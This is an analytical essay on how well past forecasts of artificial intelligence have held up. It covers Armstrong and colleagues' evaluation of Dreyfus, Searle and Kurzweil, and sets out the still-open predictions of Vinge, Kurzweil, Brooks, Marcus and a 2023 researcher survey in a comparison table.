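Dreyfus and Searle did not publish lists of dates. To judge them, Armstrong and colleagues went through arguments that were not meant as forecasts and counted as a prediction any claim about future AI that evidence could refute.

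They admired Dreyfus's 1965 report. He had correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he expected a cycle in which early success leads to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He also gave the right reasons, such as the trouble that computers would have with ambiguous language. But he went too far when he wrote that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run they would have to think about machines that were not digital.

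The study compares Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers were leading mathematicians and engineers, some of whom had built computers or programming languages, and they had divided the problem sensibly. They expected ten people to make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. In 1965 an impartial observer would have trusted them over Dreyfus, a philosopher with no training in the field, and would have been wrong. The comparison is a reason not to judge forecasts by credentials alone, but it covers only two cases, chosen because they were famous.

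A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the chapter on Dreyfus, thought there was nothing to learn from him. If three-quarters of the items in a collection belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" is right 75 per cent of the time without examining them, and a critic who always answers "never" may do well for the same reason. Dreyfus also said which tasks would cause trouble and why, which a program that always gives the same answer cannot do. But the objection does apply to his general verdict, which he maintained for decades, that digital computers would not match human intelligence.

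From Searle's 1980 paper on the Chinese Room, Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help engineers design better AI.
- Symbolic AI will fail because its designers credit simple programs with an understanding they lack.
- Other things being equal, a team that builds a machine from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

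They judged the claims about philosophy and symbolic AI correct, and thought it too early to judge the one about components. Their verdict on philosophy is doubtful. They cited the move away from symbolic AI as proof, but engineers made that move because neural networks worked better, without any philosopher first explaining meaning to them. The prediction about components looks worse than it did in 2014, since the leading systems of 2026 run on ordinary digital chips. This does little to weaken Searle's argument, because he never made the prediction and his argument allows a machine without understanding to do everything a person does.

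The same study tested Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns by imagining alternative histories. A large meteor could have delayed the evolution of intelligent life by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution. Either event would have moved the dates on Kurzweil's long historical charts, so Armstrong and colleagues doubted that any law fixes them. They found it much harder to imagine a technological civilisation in the past fifty years whose computers did not improve exponentially. This is a reason to trust the trend in computing more than Kurzweil's broader law, though what people find easy to imagine is only a rough test.

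### The dates that are still open

Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. Nobody had created it by then, but a lenient judge could still count the prediction as correct if a laboratory builds such a machine in 2029 on the kind of hardware that existed in 2023. His later deadline, 2030, is clearer because it is for superhuman intelligence itself.

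Kurzweil kept his predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In a Guardian interview that June, he defined "human-level" as matching the most skilled people in a field and said AI would do this in most respects by 2029. He allowed a few more years for exceptions such as writing prize-winning screenplays and developing deep new ideas in philosophy.

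Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date but changed what he predicts for it. In 2005 he wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. In a 2024 interview he spoke of people expanding their own intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains to computers. The two figures measure different things, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

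How close AI is to meeting Kurzweil's 2029 prediction depends on what counts as human-level AI. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. The models of late 2026 are stronger still, and can write and repair large programs and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. For work with text, mathematics or code, the prediction already looks reasonable, and by a lenient standard it might come true before 2029. If human-level AI must also nurse patients and mend pipes, the prediction depends on robotics too, where progress has been much slower.

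Forecasters disagree partly for this reason. The dates below concern quite different achievements.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2024 | AI matches the most skilled people in most respects | By 2029 |
| Marcus, for 2026 | Somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities | Not in 2026 or 2027 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even chance by 2047 |
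| The same survey | Machines can fully take over every occupation | Even chance by 2116 |
| Brooks, 2018, still open in 2026 | A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 |
| Brooks, 2018, still open in 2026 | A robot understands that people exist in the way a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts ran the survey of researchers. Its two results are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the researchers' estimate for jobs was 69 years later than their estimate for tasks. Their answers evidently depended on how the question was framed. The estimate for tasks was also thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022, and the researchers gave it before any of today's leading systems existed. The survey is better evidence of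 how much experts disagreed in 2023 than of what they would say now.

Experts have not been especially good at predicting such dates. Among the forecasts of human-level AI that Armstrong and colleagues collected, excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so experts disagreed with each other about as widely as non-experts did.

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. People who have compared his forecasts with events sometimes say that he is right but about ten years early, which would move the date to around 2039. Others think that things take about twice as long as he expects, which would move it to 2059. Neither rule is reliable, because his mistakes were uneven. He was too early about virtual reality and new kinds of hardware but did better with software such as speech recognition and machine translation, and human-level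 AI is mainly a software problem.

Vinge's limit is only a year later than Kurzweil's, but it is harder to meet because it requires machines to be clearly superhuman. If machines first match skilled people in 2029, they will have until the end of 2030 to reach that level. Vinge would not have found that too short, since he thought the final step might take days or hours.
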